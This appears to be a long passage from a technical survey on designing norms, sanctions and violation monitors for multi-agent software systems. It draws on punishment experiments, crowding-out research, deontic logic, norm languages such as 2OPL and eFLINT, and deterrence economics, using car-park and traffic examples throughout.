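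At step 5,000, the researchers added new free riders to populations that used the adjusted fine. When agents punished without sending a message, 100 newcomers were enough to make cooperation collapse, but cooperation stayed high with up to 200 when a message accompanied the punishment.

Messages increase cooperation in this model by construction, since a message raises salience and salience raises the probability of cooperating. The simulation estimates the size of this effect, given the weights. Agents pay to punish, but they ignore that expense when they decide whether to punish again. The model therefore cannot represent the building office that pursues no cases because it loses 1 euro on each.

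### The same comparison with people

Villatoro and colleagues tuned the weights with data from joint work with experimental economists. A laboratory experiment from the same collaboration provides a better test, because its participants were people rather than programmed agents. In *Punish and Voice*, Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues (2013) had 144 students at the University of Valencia play a public-goods game in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round, a student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool that benefited the whole group.

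Students could only contribute in the first ten and last ten rounds. In the middle ten, a third of the groups could also punish, and each punishment point cost the punisher 1 and the target 3. Another third could send a message saying "One should contribute X", with one of three reasons: that everyone would be better off, that it was the right thing to do, or that there would otherwise be consequences. The remaining groups could do both.

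| Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishment only | Message only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–10, neither available | 6.25 | 8.33 | 8.23 |
| Rounds 16–20 | 10.65 | 9.90 | 14.46 |
| Rounds 21–30, neither available | 3.75 | 5.05 | 9.08 |

Groups with both instruments contributed the most, and only their average contribution was higher in the last ten rounds than at the start. Students who could only punish did so 5.68 times as often as students with both instruments. In the middle rounds, groups with both instruments earned 31% more on average than groups that could only punish.

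These results moderately support Castelfranchi's view that punishment is mainly communication. The message made the fine far more effective, but the message alone did no better than the fine alone, and its effect wore off when nothing happened to people who ignored it. The evidence is also fairly thin, with only twelve groups per condition. The overall difference between the three conditions is not statistically significant in rounds 16–20 (p = 0.07), although it is in the last ten rounds (p = 0.04).

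The message may also have worked because "One should contribute 15" gave four strangers a number to coordinate on, which would help even if none of them felt any duty. Andrighetto and colleagues ran a matching simulation with agents that track salience and found similar trends, but a model can reproduce a trend through a different mechanism, and cooperation among its agents declined faster than among the students once punishment and messages ended. They also acknowledge a conflicting experiment by Marco Janssen and others, in which people who could both communicate and punish sustained cooperation less well than people who could only communicate.

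### When a fine weakens the motive

In the simulations, observing punishment always increases the norm's salience. A fine can be too small to work, but it can't make agents care less about the norm. Conte and Castelfranchi warned in 2001 that fines sometimes have this effect on people, but the agent architectures that came out of their programme left out that possibility.

An incentive can weaken a person's other motives for complying, an effect economists call crowding out. Most economic models assume, without stating it, that incentives and other motives don't affect each other. *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, 2012) calls this assumption separability. Suppose a driver gains 2 euros by speeding and values obeying the limit at 2.50 euros, so she obeys without a fine. Under separability, a fine of 1 euro raises her total reason for obeying to 3.50. But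 if the fine reduces her sense of duty to 0.50, the total is only 1.50 and she speeds. If her sense of duty stayed at 0.50, a fine of 2 euros would bring the total back to 2.50 and she would obey, so an incentive that fails when small may still work when large.

In the best-known experiment, run in Haifa in 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini recorded how often parents at ten private day-care centres collected their children late (*A Fine is a Price*, 2000). After four weeks, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were ten or more minutes late. Twelve weeks later, they dropped the fine without explanation.

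| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before | With the fine | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

After the fine was introduced, lateness doubled and stayed high. One explanation is that the fine worked like a price, making the teachers' extra time something parents could buy. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting would then have felt that they had paid for the time. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe this explanation as intuitively powerful in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*

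Gneezy and Rustichini also developed an explanation that does not require parents' values to change. The contract did not specify what would happen to parents who came late, so they had to guess. Suppose a mother values an extra half-hour at 15 shekels, but thinks there is a 5% chance that her child will lose the place if she is late, a loss she values at 1,000 shekels. The expected loss of 50 shekels is greater than the benefit, so she comes on time. When the centre introduces a fine of 10 shekels, she infers that it will do nothing worse, so she comes late. After the centre drops the fine, she still has no reason to fear anything worse. This explanation fits the timing, since lateness rose over three or four weeks, as if parents were testing the centre's reaction, and did not fall back after the centre dropped the fine.

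If this explanation is right, the most famous case of crowding out may not involve any crowding out of moral motives. Designers of software systems would also be wrong to dismiss the case as a quirk of human psychology, because a delivery robot that had been avoiding violations for fear of a ban from the building would react to a small fixed fine as the mother did.

Other experiments are harder to explain by information about penalties. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, Bowles describes an experiment by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello in which children under two readily helped an adult reach an object. After the adult rewarded them with a toy for helping, their rate of helping fell by 40%, even though they had no contract to reinterpret or penalty to fear. Psychologists call this effect overjustification. Rewarding people for something they already enjoy can weaken their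 feeling that they do it by choice.

Anger can have a similar effect. In December 2001, the Boston Fire Department replaced unlimited paid sick leave with a limit of 15 days, after which it would dock pay. Sick calls on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold, and the commissioner cancelled the firemen's holiday bonuses. Annual sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431. Bowles suspects many firemen felt insulted and gave up their ethic of coming to work even when unwell. He also thinks a heavier penalty would have reduced sick leave, though it might not have worked for parts of the job that nobody can measure, such as bravery.

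### How general the effect is

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes surveyed fifty experiments and found that crowding out was common. They less often found the opposite, crowding in, where an incentive strengthens the motives it is added to. One example is the public-goods game in which players pay to fine free riders. A fine from a fellow player who gives up money to impose it can show that others care about the norm, whereas a fine from an employer may show distrust or a wish to control.

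The Valencia experiment is at least consistent with this pattern. Contributions in the groups that could only punish fell to 60% of their starting level once punishment ended. Contributions in the groups that had only sent messages fell to 61% of theirs, so fines did no more harm to voluntary cooperation than messages did.

Many incentives work as intended. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite American windscreen installers and Tunisian sharecroppers, who responded to pay much as textbooks predict, and former convicts in Italy, who committed fewer crimes when they faced longer sentences for reoffending. They contrast these cases with a Norwegian policy of fining hospitals for long stays, which lengthened the stays, and an English policy that greatly shortened hospital stays by relying on managers' shame and pride.

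The dispute is mainly about what causes crowding out, not whether it occurs. If money itself displaces morality, designers should use fewer incentives. Bowles suspects instead that the cause is often the relationship between the two sides or the message people take from the incentive. In Haifa, that message was that lateness was acceptable if paid for. Where the message is the cause, a designer could change it while keeping the fine.

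A French city seems to have done that when it began to fine parents for late collection from its municipal day-care centres. After a year, its experience was contrary to the Haifa result. The city had included parents in a working group and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused the staff. It also scaled the fine to the length of the delay and the parents' income, and kept the right to exclude children as a last resort. The case supports both explanations of the Haifa result and so does not distinguish between them, because parents could learn from the justification that lateness was still wrong and from the threat of exclusion that they risked more than a fine.

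*The Devil Is in the Details*, a review of Bowles's later book *The Moral Economy*, accepts his goal of combining incentives with moral messages but argues that economists have to study local institutions to achieve it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to calculate a fine from a payoff table alone. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes would still use game theory, but would count a policy as feasible only if its outcome is a Nash equilibrium given the motives people will have once the incentive is in place. After choosing a fine, the designer must therefore recalculate the payoffs of the driver who values obedience at 2.50 euros. If a robot's owner has fixed its goals, its payoffs change only by the amount of the fine, although its beliefs about what else might happen to it can still change.

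## How norms are written down for software agents

A designer can attach a fine to a violation only if something can detect it, and in a software system that is usually a program. For example, a car park for driverless cars from several companies might have the norm "do not park without paying". Most people would understand this, but a programmer has to know whether a car must pay before it stops, within a few minutes of stopping or before it leaves, whether ambulances are exempt, and what a car that has failed to pay should do next. Some notations for norms cannot express these details.

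*Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2018) sorts norms by what they forbid. A norm can forbid a state (being parked in a bay without having paid), an action (driving into a bay without having paid) or a pattern of behaviour over time (failing to pay within ten minutes of parking). In general, the more a notation can express, the more computation it takes to check a system against norms written in it.

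### Deontic formulas and the duty to make amends

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. If F means "it is forbidden that", the norm against parking without paying is written F(parked and not paid). In standard deontic logic, an ideal world is one in which everybody meets all their obligations. Something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, and forbidden if it is true in none. A violation is a mismatch between the actual world and the ideal ones, such as a car being parked without payment.

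The formula is useful for drawing conclusions. If a delivery contract obliges a car to park, it follows from the contract and the formula that the car ought to pay, although nobody has said so. But the formula contains no deadline and no sanction, and the standard logic runs into trouble with contrary-to-duty obligations, which are obligations that arise because an agent has violated another one. Suppose that a car park has these rules, and that a car breaks the first of them:

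1. The car ought to pay on arrival.
2. It ought to be that, if the car pays on arrival, it does not pay at the exit.
3. If the car does not pay on arrival, it ought to pay at the exit, at twice the price.
4. The car does not pay on arrival.

In every ideal world the car pays on arrival and so, by rule 2, does not pay at the exit. The car therefore ought not to pay at the exit, but sentences 3 and 4 imply that it ought to. Standard deontic logic does not allow conflicting obligations, so the four sentences contradict each other, even though any motorist would accept them. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle of this form in 1963. Rewriting rule 3 as a statement about ideal worlds removes the contradiction, but it also removes the duty to pay at the exit, because no ideal world contains a car that failed to pay on arrival.

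### Violations as facts

Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger suggested reading "it is obligatory to pay" as "not paying implies a violation". Programmers usually write this implication as a counts-as rule, a form they took from the philosopher John Searle. Searle distinguished brute facts, such as a car's position, from institutional facts, which exist only because some institution recognises them. A counts-as rule derives an institutional fact from other facts. For example, being in a parking bay without having paid counts as a violation.

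If the designer gives each kind of violation its own name, the rules about paying on arrival and at the exit no longer conflict.

| Paid on arrival | Paid at the exit | Violations when the car has left |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | None |
| No | Yes | Late payment |
| No | No | Late payment, non-payment |
| Yes | Yes | Double payment |

Each row describes a possible outcome, and a car can commit two violations without contradiction. A car that has missed its payment on arrival can still choose between one violation and two. If the designer used one label for all violations, late payers and non-payers would look the same, and a car that had missed the first payment would have no reason to make the second.

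Violation facts therefore solve the logical part of the problem, but they only classify outcomes. None of the rules states what the car ought to do now. The car has to work that out from the violations it could still commit, or from the sanctions attached to them, and two mild violations may or may not be better than a serious one.

### One pass through a 2OPL program

2OPL (Organisation Oriented Programming Language) turns counts-as rules into a running system. *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics* (Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, 2008) presents a simplified version, using the example of a railway platform where passengers need tickets. The same kind of program for the car park has a list of the agents and four other parts.

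| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Initial facts | not in bay, not paid, not left |
| Effects of actions | *park* turns "not in bay" into "in bay"; *pay* turns "not paid" into "paid"; *leave* turns "in bay" into "not in bay, left" |
| Counts-as rules | in bay, not paid ⇒ unauthorised; unauthorised ⇒ violation 1; left, not paid ⇒ violation ⊥ |
| Sanction rule | violation 1 ⇒ fined 50 |

The symbol ⊥ marks a violation that the system must never allow, so the rule containing it works like a barrier at the exit. Suppose that a car parks without paying. The interpreter then goes through these steps:

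1. It applies the action. The brute facts are now "in bay, not paid, not left".
2. It closes the state under the counts-as rules, which means applying them until they yield nothing new. The first round adds "unauthorised", the second adds "violation 1", and a third adds nothing.
3. It checks the result for violation ⊥. If it had found one, the action could not have taken place and the car would still be outside. Here there is only violation 1, so the action stands.
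4. It applies the sanction rule and adds "fined 50" to the brute facts.

If the car now tries to leave, the interpreter derives violation ⊥ and the car stays. If it pays, the interpreter recomputes the institutional facts, finds no violation, and lets the car leave. The fine remains because it is a brute fact and no action has removed it.

In this simplified version, a car that stays unpaid all day gets no larger fine than one paid for a minute late. The interpreter derives the violation again at every action, but "fined 50" is already among the facts, so adding it again changes nothing. A designer who wants the fine to grow has to add more facts and rules.

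The cars do not need to be able to read these rules. Dastani and colleagues assume that the system can observe every action, but not that agents can reason about norms. The barrier works whether or not a car knows the rules, but a fine deters only a car that expects it, so a car that cannot read the rules has to learn about the 50-euro fine in some other way, perhaps by being fined.

A designer can also prove properties of such a program before any agent arrives. For the railway platform, Dastani and colleagues give a logic for stating that entering without a ticket always leads to a fine, and they prove that nobody can board without one. Bulling and Dastani treat sets of norms and sanctions as mechanisms in the game-theoretic sense. SourceForge's *2OPL* (2010) describes an interpreter for the language, based on the logic programming language Prolog.

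Counts-as rules handle simple exceptions by adding conditions, such as "in bay, not paid, not an ambulance". These lists can become long, since an off-duty ambulance, for example, should probably pay. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* warns that people often have to write norms by hand, and that it may be even harder to find the reasons that suspend a norm or bring it back into force. Deadlines are a more serious gap. The rule above puts a car in violation as soon as it parks unpaid, so the car has to pay before driving in. To allow a ten-minute grace period, the environment must keep a clock for each car and supply the fact "ten minutes up". Dastani and colleagues left norms with deadlines to future work.

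### Forbidden transitions

A designer can also list the moves that agents must not make. For one car, the car park has four states, depending on whether the car is in a bay and whether its fee is paid. The norm forbids the move from "outside, unpaid" to "in a bay, unpaid", and a program detects violations by looking up each move in the list. Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws restrict actions in this way.

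The list of forbidden moves and the counts-as rule give different results when a ticket runs out. If a car has paid for one hour and stays for two, the counts-as rule puts it in violation when the first hour ends. The list does not, because the car did not enter the bay unpaid, unless the designer also forbids staying in a bay unpaid. Whether omitting that prohibition is a defect depends on whether the operator cares about how cars enter or about who occupies the bays.

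Forbidden transitions can cover joint moves, such as two cars driving into the same bay at once. In principle, the designer can easily make an exception by leaving a move off the list. But the list grows quickly with the number of cars. Ten cars with four states each give the car park 4¹⁰ states, or more than a million, so in practice designers describe the forbidden moves by conditions. A norm can depend on deadlines or past events only if the states record them.

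A list of forbidden moves cannot include sanctions. If the designer enforces the list by deleting those moves, agents can only lose options. Bulling and Dastani point out that norms with sanctions can also create options, because a sanction changes the facts on which other actions depend. For example, a car can contest a fine only after receiving one.

### Triggers and deadlines

Conditional norms have time built in. Each consists of a trigger, an obligation or prohibition, a deadline and a sanction. The parking norm might be:

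(arrives in a bay; obligation: paid; ten minutes up; fined 50)

Suppose a car arrives at 9:00. It meets the obligation if it pays by 9:10; otherwise it violates the norm and is fined. A car that leaves unpaid at 9:05 still violates the norm at 9:10, because Alechina, Dastani and Logan define an obligation as staying in force until the agent meets or violates it, even if the trigger no longer holds.

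To detect this violation, a program has to check the earlier states of the run for the trigger and confirm that no payment followed. The current state is not enough, because at 9:10 two unpaid cars may be driving along the street outside, one that parked at 9:00 and one that never parked. The program doesn't have to check later states, so it can decide immediately.

A program can detect violations of an obligation only if the obligation has a deadline. "Whenever a car parks, it eventually pays" is a correct formula of linear temporal logic, but a car that has not paid today may still pay tomorrow, so a program can never report a violation. In *Constraint Rule-based Programming of Norms for Electronic Institutions*, García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues list deadlines among the things a norm language needs, because nobody can sanction the violation of an obligation without one.

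A prohibition, by contrast, requires the agent to avoid something until the deadline. "Do not leave before paying" becomes a prohibition on leaving that starts when the car arrives and ends at the "deadline", which is payment. Exceptions go into the trigger, as in "arrives in a bay and is not an ambulance".

Conditional norms can also express what a car should do after a violation, because the sanction of one norm can trigger another. In the car park, "fined 50" could trigger an obligation to pay double within the hour, with a wheel clamp as the sanction for not paying. Alechina, Dastani and Logan describe a more compact notation for such sequences, in which the obligations form a chain. Their example is an invoice that a customer must pay within 7 days, or else with 5% interest within 15 days, or else with a total of 10% interest within a month.

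In *A Framework for Programming Norm-Aware Multi-Agent Systems*, Dybalova, Testerink and colleagues connect a later version of 2OPL, which has conditional norms, to norm-reading agents written in a language called N-2APL. When a norm comes into force, the agent it applies to receives notice of the obligation, the deadline and the sanction. The agent adopts the obligation as a goal, with a priority that reflects how much it wants to avoid the sanction. Castelfranchi would call complying for this reason sub-ideal. The agent then schedules its goals, favouring the most important. If a delivery car gives its delivery priority 5 and avoiding a fine priority 3, and has no time for both, it will make the delivery and accept the fine.

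These agents also drop any plan that would miss its deadline. Dybalova and colleagues argue that continuing is pointless because the agent will incur the sanction anyway. In the car park, a car that detects at 9:09 that it cannot pay by 9:10 would not pay at all. Without a second obligation, the operator gets the fine but not the parking fee.

Critics have argued that temporal logic cannot represent norms of this kind at all. The argument uses a privacy rule: nobody may collect personal data without a court's authorisation, but someone who does so and destroys the data before looking at them is excused. Alechina, Dastani and Logan reply that the trouble comes from a bad translation, which renders "permitted" as "will eventually happen". A car with permission to park need not ever park. They sort the possible runs instead, and the same can be done for the car park with three formulas:

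- In a fully compliant run, no car is ever in a bay unpaid.
- In a weakly compliant run, some car is in a bay unpaid, but a double payment eventually follows every such case.
- In a violating run, some car is in a bay unpaid and no double payment ever follows.

Every run falls into exactly one of these classes, so the norm and its remedy can be expressed in ordinary temporal logic, which answers the charge of paradox. To catch violators while the system runs, however, a designer would have to replace "eventually" with a time limit, which Alechina, Dastani and Logan say real rules usually have.

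### Norms with a memory

Some norms depend on more of the past than a single triggering event. For example, the operator of a car park without a barrier may want to ban cars that have twice left without paying. In *Automatic Synthesis of Dynamic Norms for Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues write such norms as finite-state machines, whose states are separate from those of the environment. At each step, the machine reads the current facts, moves to its next state and outputs the actions that are illegal for each agent.

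| State of the norm | What changes the state | What the car may not do |
|---|---|---|
| No unpaid exit | An unpaid exit | Nothing |
| One unpaid exit | Another unpaid exit | Nothing |
| Two unpaid exits | Nothing | Park |

Two cars at the entrance, both outside and ready to pay, can have different rights because of what they did last month. The basic norm needs only a two-state machine. Arrival moves it from "nothing owed" to "fee owed", payment moves it back, and leaving is illegal in the "fee owed" state.

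Designers have to choose the facts carefully. If the three-state machine took "unpaid" as its input, a car parked in a bay for two steps without payment would count as a repeat offender, because the machine advances at every step where the fact holds. "Unpaid exit" avoids this if it holds for only one step per visit.

A machine can enforce a deadline by counting steps, exempt ambulances by leaving their actions off the list of illegal ones, and put a car that has violated a norm into a state with special rules. Because its memory is finite, it can count only up to a fixed limit, so it cannot implement "no car may have more unpaid visits than paid ones" unless the number of visits is capped. In the basic version, illegal actions are unavailable, so cars need not read the norm, but to plan ahead, a car needs to know how close it is to a ban. Algorithms can construct such machines from a description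 of what the system should achieve.

### A sentence in a prompt

An agent built on a language model can receive the norm in plain language as part of its instructions: "Do not park without paying. Pay within ten minutes, or pay double before you leave. Ambulances on call are exempt." The second and third sentences add a deadline, a remedy and an exception without formal notation.

However, the sentence does not define a procedure for detecting violations. A person, another model or a program using one of the formal notations has to decide whether the car complied, and they may disagree about what "on call" means. This is also the only representation that the agent must be able to read, since it has no effect otherwise. Experiments have to measure how reliably language models follow such sentences.

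Dybalova and colleagues distinguish endogenous norms, which a programmer builds into the agents, from exogenous norms, which a separate component applies to them. They note that with endogenous norms alone it is unclear how a system would cope with violations, because nothing detects them. Prompts have a further disadvantage, since the operator of the car park does not write the prompts of other companies' cars. The operator can send the cars the rule as a message, but their owners decide whether it reaches the model and with what authority.

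| Notation | Deadlines | Duties after a violation | History | Exceptions | Must agents read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontic formula | Only with added operators for time | Contradictory in the standard logic | No | By rewriting the formula | No, if a program checks it |
| Counts-as and sanction rules | Only with a clock in the environment | Yes, with separate violation facts | Only what the state records | By adding conditions | No |
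| Forbidden transitions | Only with a clock in the environment | Only as restrictions on later moves | Only what the state records | By leaving moves off the list | No |
| Conditional norm | Yes | Yes, through a second norm | Back to the trigger | In the trigger | No |
| Finite-state machine | Yes, by counting steps | Yes, through special states | Yes, up to a fixed limit | By agent and by state | No |
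| Sentence in a prompt | Yes | Yes | If the agent keeps a record | Yes | Yes |

### Electronic institutions

Working systems usually combine several of these ideas. An electronic institution regulates agents that interact by sending messages, such as bidders in an auction. Designers specify it in a language called ISLANDER, and a program called AMELI runs it and mediates between the agents, allowing only the interactions in the design. An electronic institution for the car park might let a car move from "request a bay" to "bay granted" only through "pay". A car could not then get a bay without paying, and the design would need no separate rule forbidding it.

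This works well for messages, because AMELI controls whether they arrive. But AMELI cannot make an agent do something, such as pay after winning an auction. García-Camino and colleagues compare this to a firewall, which permits or blocks messages but does not track what any application is obliged to do.

García-Camino and colleagues use a rule language that records each agent's obligations, permissions and prohibitions as explicit facts. In their example, a Dutch auction, the auctioneer offers goods at a price and participants may bid at that price. Attempted bids go into a shared record, and at fixed intervals the system applies its rules to the record until nothing changes. The rules remove invalid bids, such as those an agent cannot afford. If one bid remains, the rules can identify the winner and add an obligation to pay. The designer can make a prohibition impossible to violate in one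 part of the institution and attach a penalty to violating it in another. García-Camino and colleagues want to allow for violations partly because a forbidden action may have unforeseen benefits, even for the whole system, that outweigh the penalty.

### eFLINT

eFLINT, a language from the University of Amsterdam, is meant for laws, contracts and organisations' own policies. Its programs declare types of facts, acts, events and duties. Each duty has a holder, who must do something, and a claimant, who is entitled to it, and it can have conditions under which it counts as violated. In the car park, parking would create a duty to pay that the car owes to the operator, and payment would end it. The violation condition would be "ten minutes up". Some other program would have to supply that fact, because the language has no clocks of its own.

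van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2026), in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language*, use an auction to explain how it works. Raising a hand is a physical action that counts as placing a bid. With a minimum price of 100 for a watch and an increment of 20, the first raised hand bids 100 and the fifth bids 180. When the auctioneer ends the bidding, the last bidder acquires a duty to pay 180. If payment is unduly late, the system reports a violation.

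eFLINT also separates permission from power, meaning the ability to change what others owe or may do. A bid that is no higher than the previous one is forbidden, but if somebody makes it, the interpreter reports a violation and still records the bid. 2OPL, by contrast, either blocks a forbidden action or lets it through and adds a sanction. Contracts need the distinction because an employee who signs a purchase without authorisation may have broken the company's rules and still have bound the company to pay.

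van Binsbergen and colleagues base their assessment on eleven software systems that use eFLINT, for tasks such as checking compliance while a program runs and controlling access to data. Most were experiments, but an industrial partner maintains one as an operational service. The language is for software experts. Lawyers are supposed to work in a simpler notation, FLINT, which programmers then translate.

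eFLINT automates only the last stage of the legal work, which is assessing the case. Before that, somebody has to interpret the text of the norm, then decide how the facts fit its terms, for example whether a car that stops in a bay for ninety seconds to let a passenger out has "parked". Van Binsbergen and colleagues regard both steps as matters of judgement, on which people may disagree and go to court.

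## Preventing, punishing and detecting violations

In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre ask how a designer can get agents to comply with norms that have already been chosen. They call this the norm implementation problem and treat it separately from choosing the norms. For example, a library that wants its books back within three weeks can fine borrowers who return them late or stop lending to them. If neither works, it can try something else while keeping the three-week limit.

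### Two changes to the same game

Grossi and colleagues treat each solution as a change to a game tree, a diagram in which every branch is an action and every end point has a payoff. In the simplest tree, one agent chooses between complying, for a payoff of 0, and violating, for a payoff of 1. In the car park, the agent either pays to park or parks without paying.

| | Payoff for complying | Payoff for violating |
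|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0 | 1 |
| After regimentation | 0 | No such branch |
| After enforcement | 1 | 0 |

Regimentation makes a violation impossible by removing its branch from the game tree. Enforcement keeps the tree but changes the payoffs, through penalties, rewards or both, so that violating is still possible but no longer rational.

A library can regiment the return of an electronic book, because its server can end the loan on the due date, but not the return of a printed book, because no lock or program can bring it back. Regimentation may also require the system to act early. Two trains that enter a single track from opposite ends will meet, so a program that prevents this has to hold one back before both have entered. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues warn in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* that a norm may be enforceable in theory but not in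 practice.

Where regimentation is possible, it makes a system more predictable but less flexible. If the payment machine in the car park breaks down, a barrier traps every car, whereas under enforcement drivers can leave and contest their fines later. Policy makers often favour regimentation because agents make mistakes. Grossi and colleagues find this understandable but point out that policy makers make mistakes too.

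In an intermediate method, the system lets an agent act, checks the result and undoes the action if the result is forbidden. Suppose a norm forbids throwing a six. The only way to prevent sixes in advance is to block every throw of the die, but a system that can undo a throw only has to undo the sixes. This method works for a database update, which a program can reverse, but not for a collision.

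### How much detection a fine needs

The enforced game in the table assumes that punishment never fails. Suppose instead that a car saves 20 euros by not paying, that the fine is 50, and that the operator catches and fines an unpaid car with probability *p*. Not paying then gains the car 20 − 50*p* on average. A risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about averages, complies if this is zero or less (assuming that it complies when the options are equal). For a gain *g* and a fine *f*, the condition is

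*p* × *f* ≥ *g*

With these numbers, *p* has to be at least 20/50, or 0.4. If it is 0.3, the expected fine is only 15 euros, and each unpaid visit still brings an average gain of 5 euros.

Now suppose that the operator also fines paying cars by mistake, with probability *q*. Complying costs *q* × *f* on average, so the car compares *g* − *pf* with −*qf*, and complies if

(*p* − *q*) × *f* ≥ *g*

If *p* is 0.4 and *q* is 0.1, the left side is 0.3 × 50 = 15, which is less than 20. The cars stop paying, although the operator catches the same share of violators as before. To restore compliance, the operator would have to catch half of the violators or raise the fine to about 67 euros.

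The survey *law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008), on the economics of law enforcement, gives the corresponding result for courts. The standard theory treats convicting an innocent person and acquitting a guilty one as equivalent because both weaken deterrence in the same way (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012). But mistaken convictions also discourage people from taking part in useful activities at all, as Polinsky and Shavell note. For example, with a fine of 67 euros and *q* at 0.1, an honest driver loses nearly 7 euros per visit on average and may park elsewhere.

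Deterrence depends on the product of the detection rate *p* and the fine *f*, so an operator can use fewer inspectors if it raises the fine. A fine of 200 euros with a detection rate of 0.1 deters a risk-neutral agent as much as a fine of 50 euros with a rate of 0.4. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that fines should therefore be as high as possible.

Raising the fine works only up to the amount the violator can pay. If a car's owner has only 40 euros, the operator has to catch at least half of the violations to offset a gain of 20 euros. If the owner has 15 euros, even certain detection is not enough. In an open system, an agent may escape a fine by leaving and returning under another name, so the limit is the deposit it has left with the system, however rich its owner is.

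Punishing dangerous conduct instead of the damage it causes can help when violators have little money. Suppose one speeding trip in a hundred ends in a collision that costs 5,000 euros. With perfect detection, a fine of 50 euros for every speeding trip deters a risk-neutral driver as much as a fine of 5,000 euros for every collision, and far more drivers can pay it. But speeding is usually harder to detect than a collision.

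Setting the highest possible fine for every offence creates another problem. Suppose the operator can collect at most 50 euros and catches 40% of violators. A delivery van gains 25 euros by stopping in a bay without paying and 30 euros by blocking the fire lane, which is much more dangerous.

| Fine for the bay | Fine for the fire lane | Van's average gain from the bay | Van's average gain from the fire lane |
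|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 50 | 13 | 10 |

With equal fines, the van blocks the fire lane, because the worse offence costs it nothing extra. If the fine for the bay is lower, the van parks there instead. Economists call this marginal deterrence. But the cars that save 20 euros by not paying then face an expected fine of only 12 euros, so they stop paying. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge this conflict between making offences less serious and making them less frequent. Equal fines do no harm if they are high enough to deter every agent from every offence, but the limit on payment can rule out fines that high.

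All these calculations require the designer to know what agents gain by violating the norm. A designer who does not know this can revise the fine after seeing how they behave. Polinsky and Shavell instead base the fine on the harm *h*, setting it at *h*/*p*. If leaving without paying does 30 euros' worth of harm and *p* is 0.4, the fine is 75 euros, and the expected fine equals the harm. A driver who would save 20 euros by not paying then pays the fee, but one who would gain 40 by leaving at once does not. Polinsky and Shavell would count that violation as a good outcome because the gain exceeds the harm. Their fine is a price in the sense that Castelfranchi rejects. A designer who wants the norm obeyed whatever the gain has to use the compliance condition.

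### What a monitor can establish

Both formulas treat detection as a probability, without saying what the monitor can see. Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, model this directly. For every run of the system, their monitor returns the set of runs that it considers possible, given what it observed. An ideal monitor returns only the run that took place, while a camera with a covered lens leaves every run possible. The monitor then reaches one of three verdicts:

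- violation, if every run in the set violates the norm;
- compliance, if every run in the set complies;
- indifference, if the set contains runs of both kinds.

If the set always includes the true run, the monitor never mistakes a violation for compliance or the reverse, but it may often fail to decide. A noisy camera can rule out the true run, and the monitor may then classify a compliant run as a violation or a violation as compliant. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound for a norm if it reports only real violations, and complete if it reports all of them. They prove that any monitor that sorts runs by whether they satisfy given formulas of temporal logic is sound, so the designer of such a monitor only has to check completeness.

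In one example, two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. If both are waiting, the car from the right goes first, and the cars must never be on the narrow stretch together. A monitor can tell only whether the left car gets past before the right car. If it does, the left car must have ignored the right car's priority or shared the narrow stretch with it, so the monitor reports a violation. If both cars enter and leave together, they break the rules, but the monitor cannot distinguish this from both cars behaving perfectly and is indifferent in both cases. It can therefore detect some violations but can never confirm that the cars complied.

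Three simple detectors do better. Each detects a different situation in which the left car enters the narrow stretch: the right car is still waiting, is already on the stretch and stays there, or enters at the same moment. Every violation involves one of these, so the three detectors together classify all runs correctly. Bulling and colleagues combine them by keeping only the runs that are consistent with every detector's output. Even detectors that are useless alone can be sufficient in combination. For example, if a norm requires exactly one of two robots to be on duty, a sensor on one robot is never enough to determine whether the robots comply, but sensors on both always are.

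Before the system starts, a designer can check whether a set of monitors is sufficient for a norm. This check is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can do it with a moderate amount of memory, but known methods may take exponentially long on large cases. Bulling and colleagues show that it is no harder, in this sense, than checking a system against a formula of linear temporal logic.

A sound but incomplete monitor makes *q* zero, but *p* can differ between violations. If cameras cover 40% of a road, they may catch 40% of speeding drivers who don't know where the cameras are. A driver who does know faces a *p* of 1 near the cameras and 0 elsewhere, and so speeds elsewhere. The deterrence condition therefore has to hold for each violation an agent could choose, because an average detection rate can satisfy it even when some violations are never detected. Moving the cameras at random would make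 this driver's *p* 0.4 everywhere.

A larger fine cannot deter a violation that the monitor cannot distinguish from compliance. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) describes a road with a 60 mph limit, on which cars drive at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can tell only whether a car is going faster than 70. It correctly reports a car at 80 but returns "undefined" for the other two speeds. If the authority fines undefined cases, it fines every car at 60 or 70, so *p* and *q* are both 1 for a driver choosing between those speeds. If it lets them go, both are 0. In either case *p* − *q* is zero, so no fine gives the driver a reason to slow down from 70 to 60.

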